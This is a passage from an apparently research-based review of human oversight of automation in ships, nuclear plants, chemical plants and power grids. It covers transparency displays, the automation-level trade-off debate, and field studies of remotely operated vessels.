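The evidence on showing uncertainty is harder to reconcile. In one experiment that Bhaskara describes, people trusted the system more only when it showed its uncertainty. In another, showing the system's reasoning raised trust, but adding uncertainty did not. Showing reasoning and predicted outcomes also improved situation awareness in that second experiment, but the improvement disappeared when the display included uncertainty as well. Participants rated the system easier to use with uncertainty information in one study and harder to use in another.

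These experiments may disagree partly because they displayed uncertainty in very different ways. One interface in the 2022 review put a light red border around an icon, which showed that something was uncertain but not by how much. A navigator needs to know whether the uncertainty could change the decision. An error of 200 metres in another ship's position hardly matters if the ships will pass 2 miles apart, but it matters a great deal if they will pass at a quarter of a mile. A navigator could see this if the display drew the error on the chart, but not from a certainty figure of 80 per cent.

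Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies on autonomous ships and found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. The effect on trust depends on how reliable and predictable the system is, whether the explanation helps with the task, and what people learned in earlier training. Zhang and colleagues also repeat a criticism that most guidelines for improving trust and transparency are based on subjective experience instead of experiments. Conflicting results on trust are not necessarily a problem, because a good explanation of a poor system should lower trust in it. Researchers who report only whether trust rose or fell therefore leave out whether the system deserved to be trusted.

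Zhang and colleagues propose a display that gives more or less explanation depending on the risk and how busy the operator is. This might resolve the conflict between detail and speed. But it could bring back a version of the mode problem, because an operator who sees no warning about uncertainty would have to know whether there is no uncertainty or the display has hidden the warning.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

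Most of these experiments measure whether people understand what the system is doing. But an owner who counts the navigator as a safeguard needs to know whether the navigator will reject a bad plan. A display can improve understanding and still make bad plans more dangerous, because a clear and persuasive explanation may lead a navigator to accept both good and bad plans faster.

Overall accuracy can hide this completely. Suppose that a system proposes 100 manoeuvres, of which 5 are bad, to two navigators.

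| | Navigator A | Navigator B |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 95 of 95 | 90 of 95 |
| Bad plans rejected | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Correct decisions | 95 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

Navigator A approves everything without looking and gets the higher score, but only Navigator B is useful as a safeguard. B's five unnecessary rejections could still cause trouble if the manoeuvres B chose instead were worse. To tell the two navigators apart, researchers have to give people some bad advice and report the results for it separately.

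Researchers in other fields have done this, with fairly good results. Three of the experiments in the 2022 review found that transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and none of the studies that measured decision accuracy found that transparency reduced it. This is the best evidence that transparency can reduce automation bias.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants directed unmanned vehicles on a series of missions. For each mission, the software recommended a first and a second plan. Participants carried out eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

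A navigator may find it harder to catch errors than these participants did. Participants who get bad advice in three missions out of eight soon learn to check it, but nobody would install a collision-avoidance system that was wrong so often. Participants also had outside information that could give them a reason to reject a plan. A navigator in a remote operation centre may see other ships only through the sensors the software uses, and so may have nothing to compare the software's plan with.

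In another experiment in the review, airline pilots who had to check diversion plans for aircraft did less checking when the system was more transparent. They may have found what they needed on the screen, in which case less checking was simply efficient. Or the display may have looked so convincing that they stopped checking too early, which would be a drawback of transparency.

### Poor advice in a ship simulator

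*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes an experiment that gave navigators poor advice. Seven deck-officer students, all with at least two years at sea, had to imagine they were in charge of eight ships in a remote operation centre. When a ship needed help, the participant went to a simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre became necessary. The electronic chart showed a proposed route without an explanation. An experienced navigator had drawn the routes in advance, but the students believed the routes came from a working system.

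In four of the eight scenarios, the system proposed a route that was not the best, though following it would not have caused a collision. When asked afterwards, two students said that none of the suggestions had been misleading. On average, the students rated the system's trustworthiness at 58 per cent of the scale and their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44 per cent. Madsen and colleagues thought the second figure surprisingly high for a system that had given poor advice in half the scenarios.

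One scenario shows that a route alone can fail to convey the system's plan. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and the system proposed to pass behind the first and then turn to port to get further away from the second. Participants thought it was proposing to turn to port and pass in front of both. A navigator who rejects the plan because of this misreading may be right to reject it, but for a reason unrelated to its actual fault.

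The students asked for much of what the layered displays contain. Four wanted to know which collision rules the system had used, three wanted it to mark the ships it had considered, and two wanted several options in order of preference. All the students wanted to fast-forward the situation to see how the manoeuvre would turn out.

This experiment does not show whether transparency helps navigators reject bad plans. Everyone saw the same kind of display, none of the advice was dangerous, and the researchers report the students' opinions but not how often the students departed from the poor routes. The autopilot would follow the proposed route unless the student intervened, so doing nothing in effect approved the plan. Madsen and Kim (2024) recommend in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping* that alternatives be easy to carry out, which would make it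 easier to act on a doubt.

This is the only maritime display experiment described here that is known to have deliberately included poor advice. The small experiment by Pazouki and colleagues, mentioned earlier, concerned a system that stayed silent.

### Which mistakes a display can reveal

A test of whether transparency protects against bad advice would need to include different kinds of mistake, because each layer can reveal only some of them.

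| Mistake | What might reveal it |
|---|---|
| The route crosses an area closed for a regatta | The planned route, if the navigator knows about the regatta |
| The system has missed a small boat | The markings on the detected ships, if the navigator can see the boat some other way |
| The system has taken a trawler with its nets out for an ordinary motor vessel | The label on the ship |
| The system has applied the wrong collision rule | The rule in the explanation |
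| A position sensor has drifted | The sensor status, if the system has detected the drift |

The missed boat is probably the most worrying of these. The software would base its explanation on the same incomplete picture as its plan, so it might correctly report that the chosen manoeuvre passes a comfortable distance from every ship it has detected. More explanation of this kind would make the plan look better without making it safer. Only an independent view of the water, such as a camera image, could show the navigator the missing boat.

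Such a test would also have to be large. If navigators rejected 60 per cent of bad plans when they saw only the route and 80 per cent when they saw a fuller display, researchers would need about 80 bad plans per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If one plan in 20 were bad, participants would have to work through about 1,600 encounters per display. Researchers can reduce that number by giving bad advice far more often than a real system would, as Mercado and Madsen did, but participants then learn to expect it. Researchers could instead show each person a long run of good plans and a single bad one near the end. That would take about 80 navigators per display, more than twice as many as van de Merwe and colleagues had in their whole experiment.

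## Control-room experiments in nuclear power, process plants and power grids

An explanation on the screen helps only an operator who is still following the automation. Researchers who study control rooms have long suspected that operators follow the automation less closely as it does more. They expect more automation to improve performance while it works and worsen it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

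Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for a measure that rises when software takes over later stages of an operator's work or does more within a stage. If a cooling pump stops in a power plant, for example, software can sound an alarm, work out that the pump has lost its power supply, recommend switching to the standby pump, or start the standby pump itself. Each of these is a later stage than the one before. Software can also do more within one stage, for instance by offering the operator a single action instead of three to choose from.

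### The trade-off in 18 experiments

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. It combines 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. In some, the automation failed without warning and participants had to do the task by hand.

Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people did. Two conditions got different performance ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is

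τ = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Tau is 1 if every increase in automation goes with better performance, and −1 if every increase goes with worse performance.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
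| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four results are in the predicted direction, but only the first is well supported. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the direction the researchers expect. This is defensible because they had stated the direction in advance, but with ordinary two-sided tests, only the benefit in routine work would be statistically significant. The rankings also leave out the size of each effect, so a two-second delay counts the same as a two-minute delay.

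The trade-off looked much steeper between automation that only analyses the situation and automation that also selects an action. Six of the experiments compared these two types, and in this group the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise keeping operators involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. A collision-avoidance system that proposes a route is of the second, riskier type. But the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, both from the same Berlin research group, because the other four do not seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

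Most participants were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four experiments that did not use students. With more automation, routine performance improved for airline pilots, got worse for one group of military personnel, and did not change for a second military group or for air traffic controllers. Situation awareness did not change in any of the three experiments that measured it.

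Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the lumberjack effect has little support in complex work. But these four experiments provide little evidence against it, because only the one with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown. That experiment found no effect.

### Licensed crews at a simulated reactor

Jamieson and Skraaning also tested the hypothesis on licensed reactor crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant, where a computerised procedure system guided them through tests of the pressure relief system. They worked manually or with one of three degrees of support, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close.

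Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. More automation did not have the expected effects on workload or make the crews measurably worse at handling the failure.

Slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), give figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The effect on situation awareness was large but only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). The operators' ratings of their difficulty with the procedures also differed significantly between the degrees of automation, although their measured performance did not show this difficulty. The slides mark the ratings as support for the lumberjack effect.

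The slides also re-examine older simulator studies. In a 2002 study at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. If each participant tried all three versions, the reported statistics imply that only six people took part.

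In another study, from 2009, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when systems failed. Researchers searched the recordings for moments when a crew had lost track of what the automation was doing. They looked for drops in performance and situation awareness, and an expert watching the crews pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to fall behind. They found 17 probable cases and 127 in which the crew was keeping up. After studying the 17, they concluded that performance had not shown the expected decline. The study seems to have covered only a high degree of automation, so it cannot show whether crews would have kept up better with less automation.

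Tao (2021) got a result closer to the lumberjack effect in an experiment on emergency operating procedures for a nuclear plant. Highly automated procedures improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness. Two experiments on automated nuclear procedures found opposite effects on situation awareness.

### The automation that did not fail

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, their reply to the 2020 article, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the automation in the experiment never failed. The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working, and a crew with more help from that system should, if anything, handle a stuck valve better. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to make the procedure system recommend a wrong step, miss a critical change in the plant, or stop working.

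This is a serious objection. Among the offshore cases described earlier, the experiment resembles a vessel that loses a thruster while its positioning computer works correctly. An operator who relies on the computer is in most danger when the computer treats a drifting sensor's readings as correct, and the experiment is not like that case.

Jamieson and Skraaning also classified the results in two ways. Their 2018 table lists the experiment under routine performance and leaves the failure-performance column blank. Their 2020 article reports failure performance and, as Wickens and colleagues point out, says the study did not measure routine performance. If both describe the same data, the 2018 label seems more accurate, because the crews were doing their normal job of managing a plant fault with a working assistant.

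The two sides also disagree about how situation awareness was measured. The crews answered a questionnaire about which plant parameters were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues argue that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In their 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the questionnaire picks up differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. That shows that the questionnaire measures something, but not that it measures whether operators know the current state of the plant, which they need to know in order to act.

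The exchange ended without agreement. In a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion and continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open and want more experiments of this kind.

### Why crews and students might differ

Small samples could explain part of the clash. Wickens and colleagues count eight crews in each condition. Suppose eight crews each handle the same fault with two versions of a system, and take 20 seconds longer on average with the more automated one. If this difference varies between crews with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a standard test has little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Small samples explain the situation awareness result less well, because awareness rose when it should have fallen, although a result at p = 0.05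 can easily be a fluke.

Training may matter too. Licensed operators rehearse plant failures in simulators as part of their job, which is the remedy Bainbridge recommended, whereas students learn the task in a few hours and then face a breakdown. Students cannot lose a skill they never had, so their poor performance after a breakdown must come from lapses in attention or understanding. The licensed crews' skills were still good when the experiments began. Neither kind of experiment therefore shows how a crew would perform after ten years of automated procedures.

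Crews may also do better because one person can follow the procedure while another watches the rest of the plant. The EDF study is weak evidence against both explanations, since its participants were mostly engineers working alone and more automation did not harm their failure performance. But it had only about six participants, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

Larger studies are hard to arrange. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes systematic experiments with real operators and full, changing scenarios as challenging. Such experiments also take crews away from running their own plants or training for them.

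The most important difference from laboratory tasks may be how much of the plant is automated. A laboratory task often has one automated function, and the experimenter sets its level of automation, whereas a nuclear plant has controllers, protection systems, interlocks that block dangerous commands, and automatic programs that switch groups of components on or off. Changing the procedure system leaves all of these in place.

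Jamieson and Skraaning returned to a 1998 experiment in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators had to do the devices' work by hand. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any classification, but none matched the experts' own.

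People who build and use automation have had the same trouble with the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning report that several airlines gave up rigid levels because pilots switch functions such as the autopilot and autothrottle on separately and in different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. A single level for a whole plant or vessel is a very poor predictor of how well its operators will cope with a failure. A designer can still use the finding about choosing actions by asking, for each function, whether the operator or the software makes the choice.

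### Transparency for valves and for procedures

If operators lose track because they can't see what the automation is doing, then displaying its activity should help. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested this in three simulator experiments with licensed crews. The crews benefited in the first two, where the displays showed what interlocks, controllers, protections and similar devices were doing. The benefit did not appear in the third, where automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays.

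One possible reason is that component-level automation can be puzzling. An operator presses a button to start a pump and nothing happens, because an interlock has blocked the command. A display that shows the interlock explains why. Procedure automation follows steps that the crew already knows, so there is less to explain. The location of the information may also matter, since an operator has to remember to look at a separate display. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that results varied with how far transparency information was built into the displays people used for their main task, though only one of its 17 experiments concerned nuclear power.

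The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model is the framework researchers use most, but it gives designers little general guidance. It came out of US military research and sorts information into levels, and eight of the 17 experiments used it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed attempts to validate the model. Task performance sometimes improved as predicted and sometimes did not follow the levels. Effects on workload were mostly weak. Of the two studies that reported on situation awareness, one found small improvements and the other found none. Researchers had also put different information under the same level in different displays, so two experiments on "level 2" may have tested different things.

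Skraaning and colleagues note that engineers in some fields use "transparent" in the opposite sense, for technology that works so smoothly that users do not notice it. Boeing's designers chose to make MCAS, the flight-control function involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, transparent in this sense. Hiding automation spares people information they seldom need, but it becomes dangerous when the automation can act strongly on a faulty sensor reading and the people in charge do not know what is moving the controls.

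Across all fields, the evidence for transparency is more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that covered both normal operation and automation failures. Transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and it improved situation awareness. It also made people depend more on the automation, which could do harm when the automation is wrong.

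*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which novices managed unmanned vehicles with automated advice. Transparency made their use of the advice more accurate, but showing how confident the automation was did not, which adds to the mixed results on displaying uncertainty in the maritime and military experiments. The paper also notes that experts in realistic studies often supervise automation and intervene if necessary, rather than accept or reject isolated pieces of advice. This is closer to the work in most control rooms, but harder to score.

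### Alarm floods in a simulated chemical plant

One fault in a chemical plant can set off dozens of alarms. If a cooling valve sticks, the temperature rises, then the pressure, and equipment further down the line begins to trip, each with its own alarm. Engineers commonly call it an alarm flood when one operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The operator has to work out that the stuck valve caused the other problems before choosing what to do.

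Researchers in a European training network, Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems, built an assistant for this and tried it in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Its core is a dynamic influence diagram, a model that links possible faults to the readings they would cause and to the actions that would correct them. When readings change, the model updates the probability of each fault and recommends an action. In simplified form, for two possible faults,

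odds of fault A over fault B after a reading = odds before × (chance of the reading under A ÷ chance of the reading under B).

As an invented example, suppose a stuck valve and a failed pump start out equally likely, and a certain pressure reading is four times as likely with a stuck valve. After that reading, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the stuck valve, so the model assigns it a probability of 80 per cent. A later alarm that both faults would cause equally often leaves the odds unchanged, so the software can rank it lower. This kind of method can pick out the useful alarms in an alarm flood, but only for faults that someone has included in the model.

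Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested AI-enhanced decision support with 47 participants in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control Rooms*. They collected eye-tracking and smartwatch data, process logs and questionnaires. The support reduced perceived workload and improved situation awareness in the scenarios they used. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), a paper from the same project, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues also found lower workload, along with better performance, but warned that situation awareness could fall as operators came to depend on the guidance.

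The two papers therefore agree on the benefits and differ on the drawbacks, much like the two nuclear experiments on automated procedures. The assistant both diagnoses faults and recommends actions, which would count as separate functions in the lumberjack research. A diagnosis should help an operator understand the plant, whereas a recommended action lets the operator act without that understanding. An experiment could give one group only the diagnosis and another group both the diagnosis and the recommendation, and include a fault that is not in the model. If the lumberjack effect holds in process plants, the second group should be faster on ordinary faults and slower on that one.

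### Assistants for grid operators

Grid operators usually have more time. Much of their work consists of preventing a problem that has not happened yet. They must keep the grid in a state where it can lose any one line without overloading another. For a pair of lines, the check is

flow on line A after losing line B = present flow on A + share × present flow on B,

where the share is the part of B's flow that would move to A.

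In an invented example, line A can carry 100 megawatts and is carrying 80, while line B is carrying 60. If B were lost, half of its flow would move to A and raise A's load to 110 megawatts, so the operator has to act beforehand. An assistant might recommend reconnecting lines at a substation, which changes the paths the power takes and costs almost nothing, or paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more. Either measure would reduce the load on A if B were lost to 95 megawatts.

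The operator can accept a proposal, alter it or look for another. The operator may know, for example, that technicians are working at the substation and that nobody should switch anything there that day. The operator can also test the proposal in a simulation of the grid before carrying it out. A navigator with 90 seconds to avoid a collision has much less time for such a check.

Researchers have tested the algorithms behind such assistants extensively without people. The French grid company RTE has run competitions in which software agents operate a simulated grid and score points for keeping it running cheaply. *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which an agent could send an alarm meant for a human operator ahead of time when it had little confidence in its own actions. Each alarm used up part of a budget that represented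 the operator's attention, so an agent that raised alarms constantly would exhaust the budget.

Rewarding early, selective alarms is sensible because they give the operator time to prepare. But the competition had no human operator, only a budget in the software that stood in for one. The scores measure whether an agent can recognise that it is in difficulty, not whether a person would notice the alarm, understand it and find a better action in the time left. An agent could also score well by handing its hardest cases to the operator, which is the division of labour Bainbridge warned about.

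The European project AI4REALNET, which includes RTE and the Dutch grid company TenneT, studies how people and AI can share decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic control. Tests with grid operators, like those with navigators, need to include some bad proposals from the AI. These could look fine in the simulation but conflict with something only the operator knows, such as that technicians are at the substation.

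TenneT's GridOptions tool, which Viebahn and colleagues described in 2024, gives planners several switching options for congestion expected the next day. This leaves more of the decision with the operator than a single recommendation does, which should help if the lumberjack research is right about where the risk rises. Having several options gives less protection against bad data, because a wrong reading for line B would affect all of them.

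## Field studies and interviews where the systems are used

Real control rooms have features that an experimenter may leave out of a simulated one, such as colleagues who come up for a chat, a client who wants the work finished, and alarms that everybody knows are false. Researchers have to visit the workplace or interview the people who work there to find out how operators cope with these things, and few have done so. Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for empirical research on human factors in maritime automation in *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*. They read 26 papers in full and kept eight, several of which were simulator experiments.

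### Who is aboard the ships in service

Yara Birkeland is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory at Porsgrunn in Norway to the harbour at Brevik. Its owner, Yara, says it made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023, under human supervision. According to Kongsberg, which supplied the ship's technology, the crew started at five. About a year after the autonomous voyage, the ship still sailed with three people who supervised it. Yara attributed this to regulatory issues and planned to reduce the crew to two.

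Marit and Therese, two electric cargo ships owned by the Norwegian grocery company ASKO, cross the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten. Massterly, a company jointly owned by Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, monitors them and a third ship from a remote operation centre in Horten.

The owners are moving the crew ashore one job at a time, starting with the chief engineer, whose work is already largely monitoring automation and control systems. In 2024 Kongsberg expected full approval for this later that year, but WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* dates the first approval, for a single ship, to July 2025. By June 2026, the chief engineer was overseeing all three ships from shore, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that works on the project. Marit still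 had two people on board who could take control if necessary. The project's next goal is approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

Reach Remote 1, by contrast, was built to work without a crew. The 24-metre vessel inspects pipelines and surveys the seabed. Kongsberg, which also supplied this vessel, announced at delivery that Massterly would control it from Horten. At first, people watched it from a second vessel nearby, as described in Marine Insight's *Reach Subsea’s USV Begins Fully Remote Operations Without Support Vessel*. The owner, Reach Subsea, describes the next steps in two stock exchange notices, *Reach Remote 1* (2025) and *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026).

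| Date | Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese | Reach Remote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | Starts commercial work, with observers on a support vessel |
| July 2025 | Approval for shore-based operation of one ship | |
| October 2025 | One shore operator may oversee two ships | Permit to work without the support vessel |
| February 2026 | Trial with three ships begins | Full Norwegian trading certificate replaces the temporary permission |
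| May 2026 | | UK regulator announces that it has accepted the Norwegian certification |
| June 2026 | One chief engineer ashore oversees all three ships | |

The Norwegian Maritime Authority demanded extensive reporting and risk assessments before it let Reach Subsea operate without the support vessel. A vice president at the company called the approval "a hard-fought victory". She also told Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, that the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on crewed vessels. That standard is sensible but hard to check, because the offshore industry doesn't know how often crewed DP vessels lose position per hour of work.

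The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) explains that the classification society DNV surveyed Reach Remote 1 for work in British waters and that the UK regulator relied on the vessel's Norwegian certificate. The agency calls it a "fully autonomous vessel", although its owner describes the operation as remote. Read literally, the agency's phrase could suggest that nobody needs to be watching. The announcement does not describe what watch the operators keep.

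Experience at sea has revealed problems that a risk assessment could easily miss. For example, seagulls nested on the satellite antennas of Reach Remote 1 and occasionally disrupted its connection. Reach Subsea's uncrewed vessels have now worked for more than 600 days in several parts of the world, according to Baird Maritime's *Reach Subsea reports weak first quarter results on low utilisation*. This is the company's own figure, and it gives no count of incidents. Even if nothing serious went wrong in 600 days, the underlying rate could still be about one serious accident every 200 days.

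The three cargo ships show that a chief engineer can work from shore while a crew is still on board to talk to. Kenneth Vestly, the technician who took the first shift with three ships, told WorkBoat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The next steps in the plan would remove the people he was talking to, so a good record at this stage is little evidence of how the later stages will go.

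### Ferries where half the alarms are false

The most extensive recent field study is Man and Persson (2026), *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*. Man had earlier led the study of the MUNIN trials. He and Persson visited battery-powered and hybrid car ferries in the Nordic countries, along with remote operation centres, a pilotage operator and a training academy. They observed the work and interviewed 44 people, 27 with a background in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical work. They sorted their notes and transcripts into themes. Both work for ABB, which supplies equipment to the industry, but their findings do not promote remote operation.

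On one hybrid ferry, the engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of failed battery sensors. Engineers on another ferry described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms at once. An engineer on board can check a doubtful alarm by going to look at the battery, but an engineer ashore has to infer the answer from other readings or ask someone on the ship to look. Each false alarm is therefore likely to take more time to handle from shore, and an engineer who oversees three such ferries gets the false alarms from all of them.

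Engineers also told Man and Persson that they noticed some faults before any alarm, from an odd sound or the smell of burning insulation. Most control rooms ashore provide no equivalent cues. A project at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has tried to replace some of what operators lose. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes the project's seven designs of a remote workstation, from a single screen in a van to a cockpit with a 225-degree display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. The developers tried the workstation with the small ferry milliAmpere1 and report better situation awareness and lower mental load. This is their own account, without figures, and it concerns steering. A chief engineer would need to hear the engine room, and audio would not replace the smells that warn of some faults.

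More equipment can also make the work harder. One of the centres that Man and Persson visited had up to 13 screens at each workstation, and the systems worked in different ways. The connection to a vessel dropped during one of their visits. Remote pilotage specialists suggested that a delay of more than about one second might be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. At 10 knots a ship moves about five metres in that second, which matters much more at a ferry berth than in open water.

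Participants also described mode changes like those in the accident reports. On some ferries, the automation had switched mode during a critical part of the approach without sounding an alarm, and the crew had to react afterwards. On hybrid ferries, the bridge and the engine control room also have to agree on when to switch between battery and engine, which the crew found took a lot of communication even when everybody was on the same ship.

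Nobody has yet settled how many ferries one team should watch. One ferry operator imagined two navigators and an engineer ashore for four to six vessels. At one centre, a backup operator takes over monitoring the fleet when the first operator is busy with an emergency. Participants thought this could become fragile with more ships. SINTEF describes a similar plan for the cargo ships, in which another remote crew takes over if several ships have problems at once. That crew would need time to catch up on what the other ships had been doing.

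The ferry crossings take 10 to 30 minutes along the same route, and many interviewees also expected operators ashore to get bored and let their minds wander. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, summarised by Saghafian and colleagues, one operator handled two simulated vessels, and time of day affected performance and workload more than task difficulty did. This is a good reason to study night shifts in working centres before deciding how many people the centres need.

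### Who is in charge

On a conventional ship, the captain is on board and clearly in charge. Man and Persson found that it becomes less clear who is in charge as work moves ashore. Some navigators wanted the people on board to keep control of manoeuvring for now. A fleet engineer at a remote centre wanted the centre to be in control from the start and to hand authority to the ship only when necessary. One company planned to leave the captain in charge at first and gradually give the centre more responsibility, but it had largely not worked out how control would pass between them at each stage.

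Confusion over who has control could easily cause an accident. Suppose a ferry approaches its berth too fast, and the captain and the shore operator both notice. Neither will slow it down if each thinks the other has control, and they may give conflicting commands if both think they have it. In the MUNIN trials, the operator called the captain late, but at least the captain had the final say.

People at the remote centres may also have to coordinate with equipment suppliers, ports and emergency services, as the captain does today. On the ferries that Man and Persson visited, the automatic charging equipment often had problems, such as misaligned sensors and failures to connect or disconnect. If a ferry on a tight timetable will not disconnect, the shore operator may need the supplier's help to get it moving.

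Subsea work is splitting up in a similar way. Marine Technology News' *DeepOcean Carries Out First Onshore-Managed Subsea Intervention* describes a job in the Norwegian Sea that a team led from Haugesund. The team controlled one remotely operated underwater vehicle, and people on the project vessel operated another. The job included crane work and positioning the vessel close to other equipment or structures. DeepOcean says it took one 12-hour shift, where people would normally have spent up to two weeks offshore. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026), Carsten Haagensen, an executive at the survey company Ocean Infinity, calls this kind of change a redistribution of control. He means it as reassurance, and he is right that people are still involved, but somebody then has to write down who controls what, and that work was unfinished on the ferries.

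One remote centre told Man and Persson that its business depended largely on reducing the crew, which it said accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of operating costs on short routes. As long as the rules require people on board, owners pay for both the crew and the centre. They therefore have a strong financial interest in moving the crew's work fully ashore, whatever the present arrangement shows about safety.

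### What DP operators do in automatic mode

*Autonomous and remotely operated service operation vessels in wind farms* (Degrell, 2023) is a master's thesis on the vessels that take technicians to offshore turbines. Degrell first watched four dynamic positioning (DP) operators at work on one vessel and listed their tasks. She then interviewed eight operators, all from the same company, about which tasks automation or a centre ashore could take over. She dropped one interview because the answers were not detailed enough. The operators had an average of 12 years' experience with DP.

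One of them explained that the operators adjust the DP system by hand so that it can keep working in automatic mode. Without these adjustments, the vessel could not work in waves as high as it does now. This is an important finding, although it comes from a single interview. A log may record that such a vessel held position in "auto" in, say, three-metre waves, when the system and a skilled person did it together. If an owner relied on that log and removed the person, the vessel would become less capable. Four of the seven operators expected an autonomous system to have narrower limits, at least at first.

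The operators also notice things that the system does not measure. One said that a good operator gives a red light when he feels the vessel lift, even though it is still in position, because he knows it will be out of position in 20 seconds. Two others said that they still have to check by eye which way a turbine's housing is facing. A control centre is supposed to turn the housing so that the blades stay clear of the vessel, and to confirm its position, but the operators do not rely on the confirmation.

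Clients are another influence that simulators usually leave out. The senior DP operator may override the vessel's operating limits, so other people try to persuade him to. He is blamed if he stops work and the vessel does not deliver what the contract promised, but he is also responsible if he continues and something goes wrong. One operator thought that they sometimes stopped too early and sometimes worked when they should not have. Several saw firm limits in an automated system as an advantage, which makes sense because persuasion would not change them. However, the same limits would also stop an expert from going slightly beyond them when that was safer.

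People also came up to the bridge to talk, and one operator suggested it might be better to have one person on the bridge and another ashore, away from the distractions. This is one of the better arguments for remote monitoring, because the person aboard could still feel the vessel move while the person ashore watched the screens without interruption.

Most of the operators, however, thought that certain tasks needed people on board. The vessel may be only 10 metres from a turbine, with technicians crossing a gangway, and one operator said there might be half a second to act. Another described a water leak on one engine. An electrician noticed the water was also spraying onto a cabinet, and without him the vessel might have lost its remaining engine. As with the smell of burning insulation on the ferries, a chief engineer ashore would probably learn of the problem later, from an alarm.

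The record of who did what can be unreliable. One operator recalled that an electronic log showed someone had pressed the button to take control at one of the stations, which caused a critical situation. The officer at that station denied pressing it. According to the operator, the police could not charge him based on the electronic log, whereas an entry in the official logbook would have counted as fact. This is one person's recollection of a legal matter and may not be accurate, but it suggests that companies should settle what counts as proof of who had control before they divide control between ship and shore.

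### A support system that lets the operator walk away

In a 2018 report summarised by Degrell, the Dutch research organisation TNO proposed a partial remedy for long, quiet DP watches. An intelligent support system would estimate how well the operator understands the situation and compare this with what the task requires. It would also predict whether the vessel will drift in the next 15 minutes. In calm conditions, the operator could then leave the DP desk to rest or do paperwork, carrying a tablet and a smart watch to stay informed.

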